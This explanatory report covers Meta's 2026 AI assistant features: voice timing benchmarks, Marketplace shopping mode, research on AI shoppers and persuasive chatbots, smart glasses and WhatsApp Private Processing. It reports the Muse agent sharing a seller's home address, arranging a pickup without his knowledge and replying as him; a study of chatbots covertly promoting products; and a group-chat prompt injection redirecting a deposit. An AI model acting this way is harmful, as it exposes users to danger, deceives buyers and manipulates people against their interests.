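Serving a mass audience this way is demanding. Before the launch, OpenAI sent a growing share of real voice sessions to GPT-Live while users still heard the older mode. Because a voice session sends data continuously, even while the user is thinking, the engineers learned to measure capacity by how many conversations the system could sustain with all audio arriving on time. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) lists a developer price of $0.05 a minute, or $3 an hour, before the cost of the larger model. This price is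 not what OpenAI spends to run the service, but it gives some idea of why a company with a free assistant might prefer a simpler system.

### Thinking Machines: 200 milliseconds at a time

On 11 May 2026, the day before Meta's announcement, Thinking Machines Lab previewed a model that goes further because it handles video continuously, just as it handles sound. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that only selected partners would get access.

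Thinking Machines Lab's *Interaction Models* explains the design. The model, TML-Interaction-Small, works in steps that the company calls micro-turns. In each step it takes in 200 milliseconds of whatever is arriving (sound, video or text) and produces 200 milliseconds of output, which may be speech or silence. Then it does the same again, five times a second. Inside the model, input and output form one sequence:

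input 1, output 1, input 2, output 2, input 3, output 3 …

If the user says "Wait" during a reply, the word arrives in one of the next inputs, and the model can make its next output silent. No separate component has to detect the interruption and stop playback.

Silence also takes up steps, which lets the model track time. Four seconds always take 20 steps, so the model can respond to a request such as "remind me to breathe in and out every 4 seconds". A turn-based system has no comparable record of the time between messages.

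Video works the same way. Thinking Machines notes that commercial voice systems of the time responded only to the end of speech. Asked to count push-ups, such a system might say "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because the cue to speak is visual. The participant in the last section who turned a spice jar in front of ChatGPT had this problem.

The company cuts each picture into patches of 40 by 40 pixels, passes the patches and sound through small conversion layers instead of large separate encoders, and trains all the parts together. A second model handles searches and longer reasoning in the background. It receives the whole conversation, not just a query, and the interaction model brings in its results at a suitable moment.

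The need to respond quickly limits the model's size. TML-Interaction-Small has 276 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 12 billion of them at each step. Thinking Machines said that its larger models were too slow to serve this way. It also acknowledged that continuous sound and video fill the model's memory quickly and that a poor connection makes the experience much worse.

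Both rivals thus reject the chain of small modules that Meta described in October 2025. Meta preferred that design because faults in it are easier to find and fix. Thinking Machines argues that such modules are much less intelligent than the model they serve, and that conversational skill should improve along with the model. The evidence so far on conversation quality favours using a single model, though most of it comes from companies that sell such systems.

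### How to measure conversational timing

The simplest measure is response delay, or latency, but an assistant can shorten it by answering too early. Suppose a user pauses four times while thinking, for 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 seconds. An assistant that replies after half a second of silence interrupts twice. One that waits a second never interrupts, but all its replies start at least a second after the user finishes. A delay means little without a count of these false starts and of false stops, when the assistant breaks off its reply because of a noise or a murmured "mm-hm".

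FD-bench is a group of tests for these behaviours. Its first version covers pauses, turn-taking, interruptions and backchannels, and measures the delay. Version 1.5 plays the assistant recordings in which the user interrupts, murmurs agreement or talks to someone else, or in which other people speak in the background. The assistant should stop talking when the user interrupts and continue in the other cases. Version 3 tests tool use when the spoken request contains hesitations and corrections.

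Thinking Machines published results for its model and several rivals. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a person in a video performs an action and asks a question about it.

| Model and thinking level | Response delay | FD-bench 1.5 average | Video questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TML-Interaction-Small | 0.40 s | 77.8 | 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 0.57 s | 54.3 | 54.7% |
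| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 0.59 s | 48.3 | 41.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 0.94 s | 45.5 | 56.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, minimal | 1.18 s | 46.8 | 57.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2.0, highest | 1.63 s | 47.8 | 58.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus Realtime | 2.14 s | 39.0 | 59.0% |

The lead in the middle column is large, but an average over four situations can hide a failure in one of them. If each counted equally and an assistant could only pass or fail, one that ignored every sound during its replies would score 75, because carrying on is right in three of the four, even though users would find it very frustrating. Thinking Machines writes that its model did well in all four, which matters more than the average.

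In the last column, TML-Interaction-Small ranks behind all the others except GPT-Realtime-1.5. It is good at timing when it speaks, but its answers about pictures are no better than the rest. Extra thinking made Gemini slower and worse at handling interruptions, and barely improved its answers about video.

The rival models in the table are now old. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-Live-1 improved on GPT-Realtime-2.1 by 30 percentage points on Full Duplex Bench, which appears to be the same group of tests. Adding 30 to the 46.8 in the table would not show that GPT-Live had caught up with Thinking Machines, because OpenAI started from a newer model than the one in the table, and a gain across several tests may not equal the gain on version 1.5.

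OpenAI also quoted a customer, the language-tutoring company Speak, which found in early trials that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80% less often than earlier turn-based systems. Language learners pause often, so this is a hard test. Neither company gave the number of interruptions before and after.

Blake (2026), in *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*, reported results from a broader ranking, Artificial Analysis' Speech to Speech Index. Google's September model led with 82.6, and GPT-Live-1 scored 81.5 when it used OpenAI's Astra model in the background. The 1.1-point gap in overall scores is weak evidence of which assistant is less likely to interrupt.

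### Timing what the assistant sees

A camera assistant also needs to respond to visual events at the right time. Thinking Machines adapted three video tests to measure this. In one, the model counts repetitions of an exercise aloud and passes if its final count is off by no more than one. In another, the model is given a question whose answer appears later in the video. A model that never speaks scores 25 out of 100 on this test, so a talkative model that gets things wrong can score lower.

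In the third test the model has to say "start" and "stop" as a person begins and ends an action. The score compares the two stretches of time:

score = time in both stretches / time in either stretch

If the action lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model marks it from 12 to 22, the two intervals overlap for 8 seconds and together cover 12, so the score is 8/12, or 0.67. A late reaction lowers the score even when the model has recognised the action correctly.

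Thinking Machines' claim in May that no existing model could do any of these tasks in a meaningful way is out of date. Gemini 4 Live has a proactive video setting, in which it watches a camera or screen and speaks up when something changes. Google reported that Gemini 4 Live beat the published scores of other streaming systems on two public tests of this ability, including the one with the delayed answers. Its predecessor, Gemini 3.8 Live, mostly stayed silent when Hong and colleagues tested whether it would offer help unasked.

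Aira, which connects blind people with sighted interpreters by video, is testing a prototype that describes a scene and points out details such as a dropped cloth. Google has released proactive video to developers as a preview but did not list it among the new features of the Gemini app, so most people who share their camera with Gemini Live probably still have to ask.

### No Meta product on the same tests

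None of these published scores is for a Meta voice product. Thinking Machines tested models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. OpenAI compared GPT-Live mainly with its own earlier models.

The closest Meta figure to compare with Google's 0.39 seconds is the delay of about 0.87 seconds that Meta reported for Muse Realtime Voice. The two are hard to compare because Meta's figure is for the Muse app, not Meta AI, and includes the time to show the first image of an animated face. Companies also measure delay in different ways.

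Measured response delays depend heavily on the test method. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Thinking Machines measured a delay of 0.57 seconds at the minimal thinking level and 0.94 seconds at the high level. Artificial Analysis measured 0.96 and 2.98 seconds at the same levels, according to The Decoder. Its delays were therefore 1.7 and 3.2 times as long for the same model. Meta's figure is 2.2 times Google's, which is within that range, so comparing them cannot establish which assistant answers faster.

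Outsiders could still test Voice Conversations without Meta's help. FD-bench 1.5 uses recordings, so a tester could play them to one phone running the Meta AI app and another running Gemini Live, in the same room and at the same volume. The results would be more useful to somebody choosing an assistant because they would include the effects of the phone's microphone and echo cancellation, which the published tests mostly bypass.

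### Was Meta catching up?

ChatGPT had live video on phones in December 2024 and Gemini Live had it in spring 2025, so Meta's May 2026 announcement came about 17 months after OpenAI's and a year after Google's. Google also offered screen sharing and published a list of which features worked where.

Meta was first on glasses. It began offering Live AI to owners of its Ray-Ban glasses in December 2024, several months before Google let people share a phone camera. Google's glasses, which McNeal identifies as Samsung's, go on sale on 10 December 2026, about two years after Meta's Live AI. OpenAI plans a portable speaker without a screen, according to *One model talks another one thinks*. Meta has a lead in glasses, though it now faces a competitor with a faster voice model.

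Meta AI can draw on Reels and Marketplace, material that its rivals lack. This makes it useful to someone who wants to see how other people have arranged a small balcony or to find a used table nearby. Google's advantage is in personal tasks, since Gemini Live can go through an inbox or put a dentist's appointment in the calendar. Those needs come up more often than a search for a table, so Google's tools seem to give people a stronger reason to talk to an assistant every day.

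Reach is the hardest advantage to judge. In May 2025, Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders that Meta AI had a billion monthly users across the company's apps. OpenAI said in July 2026 that more than 150 million people a week talked to ChatGPT through features such as voice and dictation. Joshi wrote in August that 63% of Gemini's users spoke to it out loud, but did not give the number of users.

These figures measure different things. Meta's predates Muse Spark and includes people who typed a single question in WhatsApp. OpenAI's counts both conversation and dictation, and Google's presumably includes short spoken commands as well as Gemini Live. If Meta AI still had a billion monthly users, 15% of them would have to speak to it every week to match OpenAI's total. Meta does not appear to have published what share of its users speak to it.

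At launch, the new features also had only part of that reach. Meta put Muse Spark into WhatsApp, Instagram and its other large apps, but it announced Voice Conversations and the phone version of Live AI for the Meta AI app, which people have to install separately. WhatsApp users who had never opened that app had no easier access to these features than to Gemini Live, and many Android phones already had Gemini installed.

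## Shopping mode: Facebook Marketplace and the web in one search

Since May 2026, someone who asks Meta AI for a desk can see a neighbour's used one from Facebook Marketplace alongside new ones from online shops. Used and new desks are hard to compare, and Meta has explained very little about how its assistant compares them.

### From styling ideas to second-hand furniture

By early March, Meta was testing product search in its web chatbot with some US users. Ticong (2026), in *Meta Tests AI Shopping Feature in Chatbot for US Users*, reported Bloomberg's description of the test. The assistant showed a row of product cards, each with a picture, brand, price, retailer link and a few reasons for the choice. Users could not pay inside the chat. Bloomberg also found that the assistant used the user's location and a gender it guessed from their name, so a request for puffer jackets brought up women's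 styles suited to New York.

The shopping mode that Meta launched in April mainly suggested what to wear, how to style a room or what to buy for a friend, using posts from creators and brands. It could also show products from catalogues that businesses had uploaded to Meta for advertising, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Meta Debuts Revamped AI Model that Draws on its Social Media Prowess* (2026).

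That suits people who don't yet know what they want. In May, Meta added nearby Marketplace listings, a map, and filters for price, style and distance, which are more useful to people looking for something specific. The additions also let the assistant search Marketplace, where Meta (2026) counted more than 3.5 million new listings a day in the US and Canada.

### One request, step by step

Suppose someone types, "Find me a used desk under $150 within ten miles." Most of the steps below are inferences about what any system handling such a request has to do, because Meta hasn't described how shopping mode uses Marketplace's own search and feed. It has documented what users can ask for and what they see, and has described the search and feed themselves.

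First, the model has to turn the sentence into search terms:

product: desk

condition: used

price: at most $150

distance: at most 10 miles

A model like Muse Spark should be able to do this easily, but it still has to determine details the user left out, such as whether the ten miles are measured from home or work and whether the $150 includes delivery.

Next, the system has to search two very different collections. A Marketplace listing may contain only a price, a photo and a word or two. Facebook's *Under the hood* (2018) gave "dresser" and "baby stuff" as examples of complete descriptions. Facebook therefore indexed the photos along with the text, turning each listing into a list of numbers. It did the same for the buyer, using profile information and search keywords, and compared the two by cosine similarity:

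similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. With only two numbers per list, for example, a search for a desk might be (1, 0). A listing that says only "table", but whose photo shows a desk, might be (0.8, 0.6), which gives a similarity of 0.8. A dresser at (0.28, 0.96) has a similarity of 0.28. Facebook used fast comparisons of this kind to narrow down millions of products, then ranked the remaining ones with a slower model that also used recent activity on each listing. The details have probably changed since 2018, but retrieving before ranking is still a sensible way to search a collection this large.

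Online shops provide tidier data. In *Ads and Commerce*, Meta asks merchants to update stock and prices in near real time, so that customers don't order sold-out items or see the wrong price. Shopping mode presumably uses some of these catalogues as well as ordinary web search, since Meta promised options "from across the internet".

Most of those options will be new, and this user asked for a used desk. A strict search would leave out the new ones. Meta describes used and new items together, which suggests that its search is less strict and might include a new desk at $140 for comparison.

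Then the system has to merge the results. A similarity score of 0.8 from Marketplace and first place in a web search are on different scales, so the system can't sort them together by score. It could reserve some places for each source, or use Muse Spark to select from both lists. Meta has not said which method it uses.

The map can easily show a desk in somebody's garage. For a new desk in a distant warehouse, it is useful only if it shows a nearby shop that stocks the desk. Showing a seller's approximate location protects their home address, but it also makes the ten-mile limit approximate.

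Finally, the user refines the results, for example by cutting the distance from ten miles to five. That removes three-quarters of the search area, because area depends on the square of the radius. If the first search fetched 40 desks spread evenly over the area, only about ten will be within five miles, so the system should search again for other nearby desks instead of just hiding the other 30. Style is harder to filter than price or distance because few sellers write "mid-century" in a listing, so the system has to judge it from photos. Meta did not name condition among the filters, which is odd for a mode that shows both used and new items.

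### Why used and new goods are hard to rank together

Reviews of a new desk help the next buyer because every copy is more or less the same. Nobody has reviewed the particular used desk a seller is offering, so the buyer has to rely on a few photos and the seller's word that the scratches are minor.

The listing may also be out of date, because the seller has to remember to mark the desk as sold. Since March, according to Meta, sellers have been able to let Meta AI answer questions about availability using information from the listing. Those automatic answers may well be out of date if the listing is.

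Meta AI can also draft a seller's listing from photos, fill in details and suggest a price. This should give the search more text to match than a one-word listing such as "dresser". But if the draft describes veneer as solid oak and the seller doesn't correct it, shopping mode could repeat the error to a buyer as fact.

A shop will often take back a desk that turns out to be wrong, while a private seller may refuse or disappear. One way to allow for this is to compare expected costs:

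expected cost = price + cost of getting it home + (chance of a bad purchase × money lost)

In an invented example, a new desk costs $140 with free delivery and returns, and a used one costs $80 plus $10 to collect. With a 15% chance of losing the whole $80, the used desk has an expected cost of $102, so it is the better deal. If its price were $130, with the same collection cost and risk, its expected cost would be $159.50, but a list sorted by price would still put it above the new desk. Meta has not said that it adjusts for these costs and risks.

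### Ranking, paid placement and seller checks

Meta's *Facebook Marketplace AI system*, last updated in March 2025, is the closest thing to a public account of the ranking, and it covers the Marketplace feed. The system gathers about 1,000 listings and predicts how the user will respond to each one, including whether they will click, save the listing or message the seller. It then puts the listings with the highest scores first. Boosted listings and advertisements come from a separate system.

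A feed relies on predictions of what people might like, but someone who asks for a desk under $150 within ten miles has already said what they want. A listing that attracts many clicks may not be the best match for that request. If shopping mode reuses the feed's scores, it may favour listings with attractive photos over listings for more suitable desks.

Meta says it removes listings it has rejected under its commerce policies and limits the spread of fraudulent or low-quality ones. Buyers can also see a summary of the seller's profile, including their time on Facebook, number of friends, past listings and ratings. This gives a buyer some reason to trust a long-established seller, but it doesn't show the condition of the item. Meta has not said whether shopping mode takes the summary into account.

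Private sellers and shops are also becoming harder to tell apart. In July, Meta introduced an app called Seller, which effectively professionalises Marketplace, according to *Meta launches a storefront platform through Facebook Marketplace* (Dent, 2026). A "nearby listing" may increasingly come from a business.

In March, Meta declined to comment on whether its advertisers get priority in the chatbot's recommendations, and it had not said whether it earns referral fees, according to Ticong. Even without priority, a business that has uploaded a catalogue for its ads has a way into the results that a small shop without one may lack. (Using shopping questions to target ads elsewhere is a separate matter.)

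### Experiments with AI shoppers

Researchers have run controlled experiments on how AI models choose products, though the ones below did not test Muse Spark.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash buy from it. Each page showed eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The researchers generated 500 pages for each of eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines. They shuffled the positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and labels to measure the effect of each separately.

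They then fitted a standard model of choice, in which every product has a score U and

chance of choosing product j = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

The table shows how three changes affect a product that a model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
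| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The same scores give the value of a label in money. For Claude, "Overall Pick" adds 1.060 to U, while price subtracts 1.623 times its natural logarithm. The label therefore makes up for a price increase of

exp(1.060 / 1.623) − 1 = 0.92

or 92%. A shop that controls this label has a great deal of influence over such a buyer.

Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row also made Claude about five times as likely to choose it, and GPT-4.1 strongly favored the first column. Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce the bias, which persisted when they received a plain ranked list with no pictures. The plain list is probably closer to shopping mode, where the model may read search results as text before the user sees any cards.

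The models also sometimes missed easy choices. When one product was rated 0.1 higher and was otherwise identical to the rest, Claude failed to choose it 28.7% of the time.

People also respond to order and price, but much less strongly than AI agents do. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), human choices shifted by 4 percentage points in response to order, 5 in response to ratings, 9.4 in response to price and 9.9 in response to persuasive nudges. The effects on AI agents reached more than 90 points. When products had equal ratings, the agents relied heavily on price. This could be a problem with used goods, which have no product ratings to compare, because a very low price can be a sign of fraud.

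Sellers can take advantage of these habits. When Allouah and colleagues had another AI rewrite one product's description, that product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the buyer. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but one raised an iPhone cover's share by 23.6 percentage points.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of single sentences such as "Only a few left in stock." They gave a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it half the time. If the model chose it 62% of the time at a premium of 8% and 38% of the time at 12%, for example, the sentence would be worth 10% of the price. Across 113,472 trials, they found six sentences that each led the model to choose the product at least 95% of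 the time when prices were equal. The values of those six ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, a large difference that the choice rates at equal prices did not show.

The models they tested included two of Meta's older ones, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model's choices depended so much on position that the researchers left it out of their comparisons between models. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) also tested Llama 3.3 and found it cautious. Given a shopper's request and two products, it chose between them in 100 of 188 cases, compared with 151 for GPT-5.4. Meta built Muse Spark with a new training recipe, so neither result is strong evidence of how it handles shopping.

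### When the assistant does the selling

In shopping mode, the person makes the final choice, so how an assistant can influence people also matters. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive, using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to promote. The last column of the table shows, on average, what share of the books a participant named as promoted were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no bias were counted as zero.

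| How the system promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Correctly identified promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

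Putting promoted books first made little difference, while persuasion nearly tripled the rate compared with the search page. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% with labels was not statistically significant.

There is no evidence that Meta instructs its assistant to favour advertisers. But the experiment suggests that a "Sponsored" label on a desk would not fully protect a shopper if the assistant were also promoting the desk. To judge whether the mode is neutral, outsiders would need to know the model's instructions about products as well as the order of the cards.

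### From finding to paying

The March test sent buyers to the retailer's website, and Meta's May announcement did not mention payment. In July, Meta added Marketplace products to room redesign, so people could plan a room around items that were for sale. This made it quicker to get from an idea to a listing, but buyers still had to contact the seller and pay.

Meta addressed payment in September with Muse, its separate agent app. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse*, the agent can fill in forms, negotiate and check out through Link, a Stripe payment service. It asks the user for approval before buying. Link then creates a single-use card number, so the shop never receives the user's real card details and a thief who later steals the number can't use it. A second agent, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet.

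Link also covers lost or damaged items, price drops and returns on eligible purchases. This reduces the risk of buying a new desk, but it is unlikely to help someone who pays a neighbour $80 in cash.

The approval step comes after Muse has searched and chosen, so the user can reject a bad desk but won't see a better one that Muse passed over.

Sataua (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* that most consumers don't trust AI enough to let it spend their money. Still, by 22 September, Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit* (2026), though downloading a free app is a much smaller commitment than giving it a payment card.

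### A keyboard for sale

The best-known mishap so far came after the technology reviewer Matt Robb let Muse manage his Marketplace listing for a used keyboard, priced at 15 Canadian dollars, on 26 September. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 described it in detail in *让AI卖个70元的键盘，结果它把陌生人招上门了！*, drawing on screenshots that Robb posted.

Muse accepted a low offer, gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup between 8 and 10 that evening. Robb knew nothing about it and was out. The buyer drove for half an hour, arrived at about 9:15 and sent a photo of the door. Muse replied, "Yep, I'm here!" The buyer left after about 20 minutes and then gave Robb a bad review.

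David Singleton of Meta responded that in similar cases reported earlier, Muse had generally followed direct instructions and asked for permission when needed. He had contacted Robb for details but had not heard back, so it is unclear how much authority Robb gave the agent. In *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, Sataua (2026) treated the case as a question of how much access such agents should have.

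Meta's examples of actions that need approval are sending an email and making a purchase. Giving a stranger a home address can do more harm than either, but a rule that covers only spending would not apply to it. Still, Robb wanted help with a real problem. Kinchlow (2026), in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address*, wrote from his own experience of Marketplace that creating a listing is the easy part and that dealing with buyers can become a part-time job.

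### Rival shopping assistants

OpenAI and Google offered checkout before Meta did. OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in ChatGPT in September 2025, and Google introduced its own version before that year's holidays, according to EMARKETER's *Meta tests AI shopping tool*. Google also had an agent that could phone nearby shops to check whether an item was in stock. But Retail TouchPoints called some of ChatGPT's first efforts somewhat disappointing. Meta's distinctive strength is local second-hand goods, which are much more useful to someone shopping for a desk than to someone buying toothpaste.

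Rivals also differ in how firmly they recommend products. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews on 117 real product questions, asking each question three times. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers where it recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the service, the answer called a product the "best" in some repeats but not in others.

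Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used logged-out sessions with no history. The same audit would be harder to run on Meta AI if shopping mode personalises its results as the March test did, because two testers with different names might get different products even if the assistant were consistent.

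## Muse Spark in AI glasses and messaging apps

Many people use Meta's assistant through AI glasses or WhatsApp instead of the Meta AI app. In May, Meta promised to bring Muse Spark to both. The glasses got it roughly on time. WhatsApp was more difficult because one of the new features has to read group chats that WhatsApp encrypts to keep Meta from reading them.

### When the glasses got the new model

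| Glasses | Meta's promise on 12 May 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta | US and Canada, "over the next few weeks" | Available in both countries by 23 June, according to Meta |
| Meta Glasses | Not yet announced | On sale from 23 June with Muse Spark |
| Meta Ray-Ban Display | Summer | Gradual US release from late July |

Sources differ on when the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses switched to Muse Spark. UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replaces LLama 4 On Its Smart Glasses* dates the switch to May. Meta wrote on 23 June that the model was "now available" on the glasses, but listed it as a new feature in its release notes for the week of 29 June. A gradual release could explain all three dates, so some owners probably waited six or seven weeks, slightly longer than "a few weeks".

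The Display glasses, which have a small screen in one lens, kept a custom version of Llama 4 for longer. UploadVR suggested that the switch took extra time because the assistant on these glasses often has to give a visual answer, with images from the web, as well as a spoken one. Android Authority (2026) reported on 29 July that the update had begun that week. Meta offered it to users in the US.

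The same update let Display owners with early access in the US and Canada ask Meta AI questions without speaking. Wearing Meta's gesture-reading wristband, they double-tap a thumb, choose "Write" and trace the words with a finger on any surface. This avoids the problems of noise and interruption.

The new Meta Glasses start at $299, about $80 less than second-generation Ray-Bans. Meta sells them in 17 countries, including Germany and Australia, and wrote that they had Muse Spark "from Day 1" without limiting this to particular countries. For the older glasses, it had named only the US and Canada. Taken literally, this means the new glasses could have Muse Spark in Germany while Ray-Bans there still ran the previous AI model, but Meta did not say whether that was the case.

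In September, Washenko reported in *Meta Ray-Ban Display getting feature updates including holographic avatar support* (2026) that the Display glasses would reach five more markets in the autumn.

### What reviewers noticed

Reviewers found the assistant a little better. In *Meta launches cheaper smart glasses without Ray-Ban*, Song (2026) describes asking it for recommendations in front of a tray of trinkets at Meta's launch event. It asked what colours and mood she wanted. When she said she wanted a cute purple keychain charm, it suggested grapes or a lavender donut. She thought this was generic but better than the previous year's recommendations. It also estimated that a plate of canapés had 280 calories and said it was unsure about one of them.

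Engadget's *Meta Glasses hands-on* reports that the assistant described the venue quickly and accurately and translated an Arabic sign, but kept mistaking the large lens of the reviewer's camera for a glasses case. When the reviewer answered someone who had spoken to her, the assistant stopped mid-sentence and continued after a pause, which she found odd. In the conversation tests described earlier, an assistant should keep talking when the user speaks to somebody else, but pausing may be better when its voice comes from speakers beside the user's ears.

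Engadget's *Meta Glasses review* is stronger evidence because the reviewer wore the glasses in daily life. She found the assistant generally "smoother and more capable" with Muse Spark. She still thought Live AI could feel like a novelty and was often surprised by how little other owners used the AI features.

Muse Spark may not be the only reason conversations became smoother. In March, two months before the announcement, Meta let owners of Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta HSTN glasses in the US and Canada interrupt the assistant and ask follow-up questions without repeating "Hey Meta". A reviewer who compares the June assistant with last year's is therefore judging both changes at once. None of these reviewers asked the old and new models the same questions side by side.

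### Search bars, group chats and Threads

Meta's other apps already had an assistant in most of the places where Muse Spark appeared. In 2024, WhatsApp was working on putting Meta AI in its search bar so that people could ask a question without opening a separate chat, as WABetaInfo's *Meta starts limited testing of Meta AI on WhatsApp in different countries* described.

A member of a group chat can type @Meta AI and a question, and the assistant replies in the group. Webwise's *What is Meta AI in WhatsApp* compares this to adding another participant. This works well for shared questions, such as where eight people can eat on Friday, but is less attractive for questions a member may not want to ask in front of the group, such as what an abbreviation means when everyone else seems to understand it.

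Muse Spark was in use on WhatsApp soon after the May announcement. That month, Meta launched Incognito Chat, a temporary conversation with Meta AI that Meta says it cannot read. Quartz (2026) reported that the feature ran on the model Meta had released the month before, which Quartz called "Llama Spark". Earlier private features, such as message summaries, had used smaller models.

Later, in November, WhatsApp began letting Android beta testers keep separate conversations with Meta AI, each with its own name and picture, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026). Mendes (2026) reported in *WhatsApp expands parental controls to teen accounts* that WhatsApp also gave parents more control and added new restrictions on Meta AI for teenagers.

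Meta was only testing @meta.ai mentions in Threads in May and does not appear to have announced a general release. Threads is largely public, so a mention there raises few of the problems that an assistant raises in a private chat.

### Side chats

In side chats, which Meta was also testing in May, Meta AI answers one member of a conversation privately. For example, someone who has missed 140 messages about a birthday party in a family group can ask what they are supposed to bring without anyone else seeing the question.

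WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing a private Side Chat feature with Meta AI* described the version that a very small number of Android and iPhone users received in June. They swiped left on a conversation, an action labelled "Ask privately", to open a dark panel where they could type a question or pick a suggestion, such as summarising recent messages or drafting a reply. WhatsApp planned to add more users over the following weeks but gave no date for a full release, and does not seem to have announced one by December 2026.

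The table compares a side chat on WhatsApp with an ordinary mention of the assistant.

| | @Meta AI in the group | Side Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the question and answer | Everyone in the chat | Only the person asking |
| What the assistant works from | What the member sends it | The conversation |
| Protection by Private Processing | No | Yes |
| Possible use in training Meta's models | Yes | No, since Meta says it can neither read nor keep the exchange |

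Other group members can see what someone tells Meta AI in a mention, but not what they show it in a side chat.

### How Private Processing reads an encrypted chat

WhatsApp messages are end-to-end encrypted, so only the phones of the people in the chat hold the keys to read them. A large language model usually has to run on a server. To answer a question about the chat, the phone must send some of the messages to that server, which then has to decrypt them.

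Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains how the company tries to process users' messages with AI without being able to read them. The server decrypts the messages in a trusted execution environment, a part of the server that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from the people who run it.

The phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine copy of WhatsApp without identifying the user. It then connects through a relay that another company runs. The relay receives the phone's internet address but withholds it from Meta, and it cannot read the encrypted request that it forwards.

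Before it sends any messages, the phone checks which software the sealed environment is running. It does this with a digest, a short code calculated from the whole program, which changes if anyone alters the program. A third party keeps a public list of acceptable digests, and the rule is roughly

connect only if digest(running software) is on the list

If Meta secretly added a line of code that saved a copy of every message, the digest would change. If Meta kept the new digest off the list, phones would not connect. If Meta put it on the list, outside researchers could examine the program and find the extra line. The second safeguard depends on researchers doing this, so Meta promised to publish the program files and some of the source code.

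If the check succeeds, the phone encrypts the request with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed environment can use. The request contains only what the task needs, so a request for a summary includes just the messages the user asked it to summarise. The server encrypts the model's answer and sends it back, and the system keeps nothing after the session ends.

The relay also makes it harder to spy on a chosen person, because nobody at Meta can steer that person's requests to a particular server. In an invented example, an attacker controls one server in 1,000 and requests go to servers at random. The chance that at least one of a user's n requests reaches the bad server is

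1 − (1 − 1/1000)ⁿ

That is 0.1% for a single request and about 31% for one request a day over a year. The design therefore protects a single question much better than it protects a frequent user over time. The attacker would not learn the user's name from the connection, but messages in a family chat tend to contain names.

### Can the sealed environment fail?

Meta acknowledged in the same post that researchers have repeatedly found ways around trusted execution environments, and that someone with physical access to a server might pass off a compromised machine as a legitimate one. To defend against such attacks, Meta encrypts the server's memory, guards its data centres, blocks remote logins to the sealed environment and requires several engineers to take part in any change to the software.

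These measures make an attack difficult, but side chats are still less protected than ordinary WhatsApp messages. An ordinary message stays encrypted on every server that carries it, while the text of a side chat is briefly unencrypted on a machine that Meta owns.

WABetaInfo wrote that audits by the security firms NCC Group and Trail of Bits had confirmed that the system met strong standards. Deeplinks' *What WhatsApp’s “Advanced Chat Privacy” Really Does* (2025), from the blog of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, says the published results of two audits cover the problems found and Meta's fixes. Those results appeared by September 2025, before Side Chat, so they concern only the underlying system. Meta has said it will also allow outside audits tied to Incognito Chat, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately*.

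The sealed environment cannot protect the model from instructions in the messages it reads. A group member could, for example, write a message instructing the assistant to tell anyone who asks for a summary that the deposit should go to a different bank account. Meta lists this kind of prompt injection as a threat and malicious users as likely attackers. Its defences mainly limit how much data an attack could extract, which would not help someone who believed a false summary. Muse Spark was also worse than its rivals at resisting such instructions in Meta's own safety tests.

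Side Chat can also search the web. This is on by default, but users can turn it off. WhatsApp does not link searches to the user's account, but the search engine still receives the search terms. If the group is discussing a relative's illness, those terms could reveal something about it.

### What the other members know, and what they can do

Only the person who opens a side chat has chosen to use it, even though other people wrote the messages. Other members do not see the exchange, and Meta has not described any way of notifying them about it. Meta has promised an in-app log of requests to Private Processing, but the log is for the user who makes them.

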